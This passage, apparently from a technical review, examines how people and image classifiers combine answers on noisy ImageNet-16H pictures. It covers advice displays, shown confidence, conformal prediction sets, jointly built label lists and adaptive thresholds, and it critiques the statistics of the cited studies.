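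Li and Steyvers also seem to have measured accuracy at each confidence level on the same 200 pictures they used to test the pairs, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new pictures. They report 4,000 pairs from 20 networks, which would require 200 participants, but the dataset has 145. Guo and colleagues report the same number of pairs. They also report a coefficient of 0.07 and a test statistic of 5.73 for the effect of the difference in separation between person and network, the same values that Li and Steyvers reported for the network's separation alone. Two different analyses are unlikely to agree on both numbers, which is another reason to treat Guo and colleagues' tests with caution.

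Pooling the noise levels also causes a problem for a noise sweep. Each person's 200 pictures came from all four levels, so someone who felt sure about every clear picture and unsure about every noisy one would score well on separation, even if they could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones at any single level. Such confidence reflects little more than how noisy the picture is, which a rule fit separately at each level already takes into account. Measuring separation within each level would avoid this, but would leave only about 50 pictures per person at each level. At 80 degrees, an average person gets about five of those wrong, which is far too few for a reliable estimate.

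## Giving a network's advice to people who see noisy images

The combination rules for ImageNet-16H use answers that people gave without seeing the network's. Outside the laboratory, people rarely merge two separate answers by formula. A doctor who uses diagnostic software, for example, sees its suggestion and combines it with their own judgment. Such advice can make people's errors more like the network's, because they may adopt its wrong answers.

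Shi and colleagues tested this on their AI safety questions. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. Committees of three were right on 61.7% of questions with this help and 62.5% without it, but they were right on different questions. Their accuracy with help was 20.6% instead of 36.7% on questions that Sonnet, working alone, got wrong, and 7.3 points higher on those it got right. People could therefore correct Sonnet on about 7.1% of all questions, instead of 12.7%. The study doesn't prove that the help caused this change, but neither advice nor rules for choosing between separate answers achieved the large possible gain from combining people's answers with Sonnet's.

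### Advice on noisy images

Advice worked better in the phase-noise experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, where the noise ranged from 0 to 170 degrees. The 132 participants had advice for 192 of the 256 images, in blocks of 48 that alternated with blocks of 16 without advice. The advice was a grid of the 16 categories beside the image, with a darker green for categories to which the network assigned a higher probability. After each answer, participants saw the correct category.

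Each participant got advice from one of three versions of VGG-19: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. All three groups did better with advice than without it, and they improved more when the network was better. The group advised by the weakest network also did better than that network alone, so the people and the network were complementary in the common sense that together they did better than either did alone.

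With advice from either of the two better networks, people's accuracy was close to the network's own, so they could have done about as well by copying it. The researchers argue that people did not simply copy, because when they were unsure, they were much more accurate than they would have been by always accepting the advice.

They also report that people who saw the network's advice were almost as accurate as if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the network's. If people advised by the two better networks came close to both this ceiling and the accuracy of the network alone, even perfect choices could have improved little on the network, unless "close" allows for gaps of several points.

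Advice should help most at intermediate noise, since people hardly need it at 0 degrees and the network's accuracy is close to chance at 170 degrees.

A later experiment shows more directly when people change their minds. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to classify each noisy image on their own, then showed them a network's advice and let them revise their answer. Second answers were more accurate than first answers, whichever of the three networks gave the advice. People switched more often as noise increased, and less often when they were confident in their first answer. Some of the extra switching is unavoidable, because people and networks disagree more often on noisier images, which gives people more chances to switch.

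About half the participants saw the network's confidence shown as shades of green, and the others saw only its top answer. The extra information helped with some networks but not with others.

| Network | Change in the odds of switching when confidence was shown | Change in the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | +56% | −23% |
| About as accurate | +41% | no significant change |
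| More accurate than people | −30% | +14% |

At these odds, someone who would otherwise be right on 60% of images would be right on about 54% with the weakest network and 63% with the best. The weakest network had no training on noisy images, and its confidence was the least well calibrated, so the display may have misled people. The experiment can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. The analysis also appears to treat all answers as independent, although each group had only 20 to 24 people, so some of the difference may come from which people were in which group.

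In both experiments, people knew from experience how well they recognize everyday objects, and they learned the right answer after every image. The researchers think this experience and feedback helped people judge when to trust the network. But someone who labels real noisy photographs may never find out which answers were wrong.

### Short lists instead of single answers

A network can also give people a prediction set, which is a short list of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The usual way to build it is called conformal prediction:

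1. Take labeled images that the network did not train on, for example 120 of them.
2. Score each image as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores and use the 109th lowest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, list every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.93, the list contains every label with a probability of at least 0.07. A network that assigns 0.50 to cat, 0.40 to bear and 0.04 to dog gives the list "cat, bear". If it assigns 0.98 to cat, the list is just "cat".

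The list works because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 121 places in a ranking with the 120 earlier scores, so the chance that it is among the lowest 109 is 109/121, or about 90%. This holds only if the new image comes from the same source as the earlier ones, with the same mix of noise levels. The 90% is also an average over all images. If half are clear and half are very noisy, the lists might contain the true label for 97% of the clear ones but only 83% of the noisy ones.

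In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested such lists on images from ImageNet-16H, with 2,751 people who gave 194,407 answers. The lists came from a version of VGG-19 that was right on 84.8% of the images, while people alone were right on 76.0%. These accuracies are close to those at 110 degrees of noise. Some people had to choose a label from the list, while others could also pick any label outside it. The first group was more accurate at every list setting worth using.

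*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) explains this result using the answers of people who were allowed to choose a label outside the list. They sometimes chose the true label when it wasn't on the list, but more often they got an image wrong even though the true label was on the list.

If people must choose from the list and it omits the true label, even those who would have been right alone will be wrong. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and find a trade-off between keeping it rare and making people as accurate as possible.

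### Lists at all four noise levels

De Toni and colleagues also used simulated people to estimate how accurate people would be with lists at each noise level of ImageNet-16H. The standard lists in the table come from conformal prediction, and the tailored ones also take people's typical mistakes into account. The gain is the accuracy with a tailored list minus the accuracy of the better member alone, in percentage points.

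| ω (degrees) | Person alone | VGG-19 alone | Person with standard list | Person with tailored list | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 5.7 |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% | 5.6 |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 6.8 |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% | 8.2 |

A tailored list can leave out the network's first choice. Suppose the network gives label A a probability of 40%, B 35% and C 25%. People never confuse B with C, but they mistake 40% of B images and 40% of C images for A. On images of A, they guess at random. With all three labels on the list, they are right 49% of the time. With only B and C, they are wrong on every image of A but right on all the others, so they are right 60% of the time.

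The gain in the table grows with noise, whereas the gain from using a formula to combine VGG-19's answer with a real person's fell to 2.4 points at 125 degrees. Much of this difference probably comes from the simulation's assumption that removing labels from the list leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. If people call 60% of bears "bear" and 10% "dog", a simulated person who has to choose between the two picks "bear" 86% of the time for every bear picture. A real person who can't make out the animal would be right about half the time. Heavy noise makes such pictures more common, and many of them are probably hard for the network too.

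Real people can also be poor at picking the right answer from a list. On two of the datasets used by Shi and colleagues, people chose the correct candidate only 11% and 16% of the time when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right. Those tasks are very different from naming a bear, but the result is a reason to doubt that people would use lists as well as assumed in the simulation.

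The simulated accuracies are also optimistic because the tailored lists use the exact confusion rates that generate the simulated answers, and because the researchers chose the length of the standard lists to maximize accuracy on the test images. Even so, the share of errors removed falls as noise increases. Compared with the person or the network alone, whichever is more accurate, people with tailored lists make 57% fewer errors at 80 degrees of noise and 39% fewer at 125.

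### Lists that people and networks build together

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order by having people propose a list of labels first. The network then removes unlikely labels and adds likely ones. The result is a list rather than a single answer, so the method succeeds when its lists are short and often contain the true label.

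The method uses two probability thresholds, a lower one for labels that people proposed and a higher one for labels they did not. One controls how often the joint list keeps a true label that people had named, and the other how often it adds one they had missed. At 125 degrees with one human label, these rates were about 95% and 70%. People had named the true label for 72.5% of images, so the joint list should contain it for about

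$$0.725 \times 0.95 + 0.275 \times 0.70 \approx 88\%$$

of them, which is what the researchers measured. They then compared the joint list with one that the network built alone to contain the true label equally often.

| ω (degrees) | Labels proposed by people | Human list contains the truth | Joint list contains the truth | Labels on joint list | Labels needed by VGG-19 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
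| 95 | 1 | 92.6% | 97.6% | 1.43 | 2.27 |
| 95 | 2 | 96.1% | 98.3% | 1.77 | 2.10 |
| 125 | 1 | 72.5% | 88.2% | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| 125 | 2 | 80.1% | 90.2% | 1.49 | 1.65 |

Starting from one human label shortens the list by 0.84 labels at 95 degrees but only by 0.12 at 125. This is what one would expect if people's answers become less informative at high noise, but the two reductions are not directly comparable, because the lists at 95 degrees contain the true label much more often. The last few percentage points of coverage require many extra labels, since they come from images where the network gives the true label very little probability, so a human label can shorten the list more. Starting from two human labels, the reduction changes less, from 0.33 labels at 95 degrees to 0.16 at 125, though the length of the joint list at 95 degrees varied considerably between random splits of the data.

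The "human" label is also more accurate than one person's answer. It is the most common answer that several people gave for each image. At 125 degrees it was right on 72.5% of images, compared with about 60% for one person. A single person would probably shorten the list by less.

### When the noise changes during use

A probability threshold for choosing which labels to show people can work at one noise level and fail at another. Suppose the list includes every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.20, and at a noise level of 80 degrees it contains the true label for 95% of images. Under heavier noise, the network spreads its probability over more categories, so the true label falls below 0.20 more often and the list omits it for more than 5% of images. People can't tell from the list that this has happened.

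Noorani and colleagues tested this by tuning the thresholds at 80 degrees and then presenting a stream of images that went from 125 degrees to 95. With fixed thresholds, the rates at which the list kept and added true labels drifted away from their targets. With an adaptive method, they stayed close. After each image, the method updates the limit $b$ on a label's score, which is 1 minus its probability:

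$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \eta\,(\text{miss} - \varepsilon),$$

where "miss" is 1 if the list omitted the true label and 0 if it didn't, $\varepsilon$ is the target miss rate and $\eta$ sets the step size. With both set to 0.05, a miss raises the limit by 0.0475, which makes later lists longer, and a success lowers it by 0.0025. The two balance when there are 19 successes for every miss, a miss rate of 5%. The method keeps separate limits for labels that people proposed and labels they did not, and updates only the one that applies to the true label.

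The method works for any change in noise, and also when people change how they choose their labels, but it guarantees only the average miss rate over a long run. With these settings, the miss rate over 1,000 images will be within about 2 points of the target, but misses can still cluster right after the noise changes. The method also needs the true label after each image, and if someone has to supply it every time, there is little reason to ask the network. When the noise level is known but the true labels aren't, it would be more practical to fit a separate threshold for each level in advance.

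Lists can still help people when the guarantee has failed. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people to label photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each person labeled 4 clean photographs and 12 with severe blur, snow or frost effects. People saw either no advice, the network's top answer, its top ten answers or a prediction set, and could always choose a label the network had not suggested.

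The researchers had calibrated the prediction sets on clean photographs to contain the true label 95% of the time. That guarantee no longer held on corrupted photographs, and the sets became much larger. For hard photographs, the median size rose from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, depending on the corruption. Prediction sets still made people more accurate on corrupted photographs than the other kinds of advice did, though on clean ones they were no better than the network's top answer or top ten, and sometimes worse.

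However, the selection of photographs favored the prediction sets. In the experiment, 90% of the sets for hard corrupted photographs contained the true label, compared with the roughly 80% that the researchers found typical of corrupted photographs in general. The top ten answers contained it for only 20% to 60% of these hard photographs, partly because the prediction sets held several times more labels. A set of 60 labels still rules out most of 1,000 classes, but with the 16 categories of ImageNet-16H, a set that grows this much soon includes nearly all of them.

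Forcing people to choose from the list raised accuracy on ImageNet-16H, but it is also riskier when the noise may change. If the lists contain the true label for only 80% of images instead of 95%, people who must choose from them can't be right on more than 80%.
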